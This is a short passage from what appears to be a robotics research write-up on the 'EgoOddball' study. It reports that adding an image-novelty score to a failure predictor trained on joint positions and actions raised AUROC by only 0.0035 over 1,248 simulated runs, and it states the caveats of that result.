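*EgoOddball* also tested how much image novelty adds to information the robot already has. It compared two predictors of failure, one trained on the robot's joint positions and past actions, and the other on the same data plus a novelty score for the current camera image. In 1,248 new simulated runs on two tasks, the novelty score raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 set in advance as a useful gain. The score was again a distance to frames from successful runs, so RND might do better or worse. The first predictor also had indirect access to the images, because the robot's actions depend on what its policy saw.
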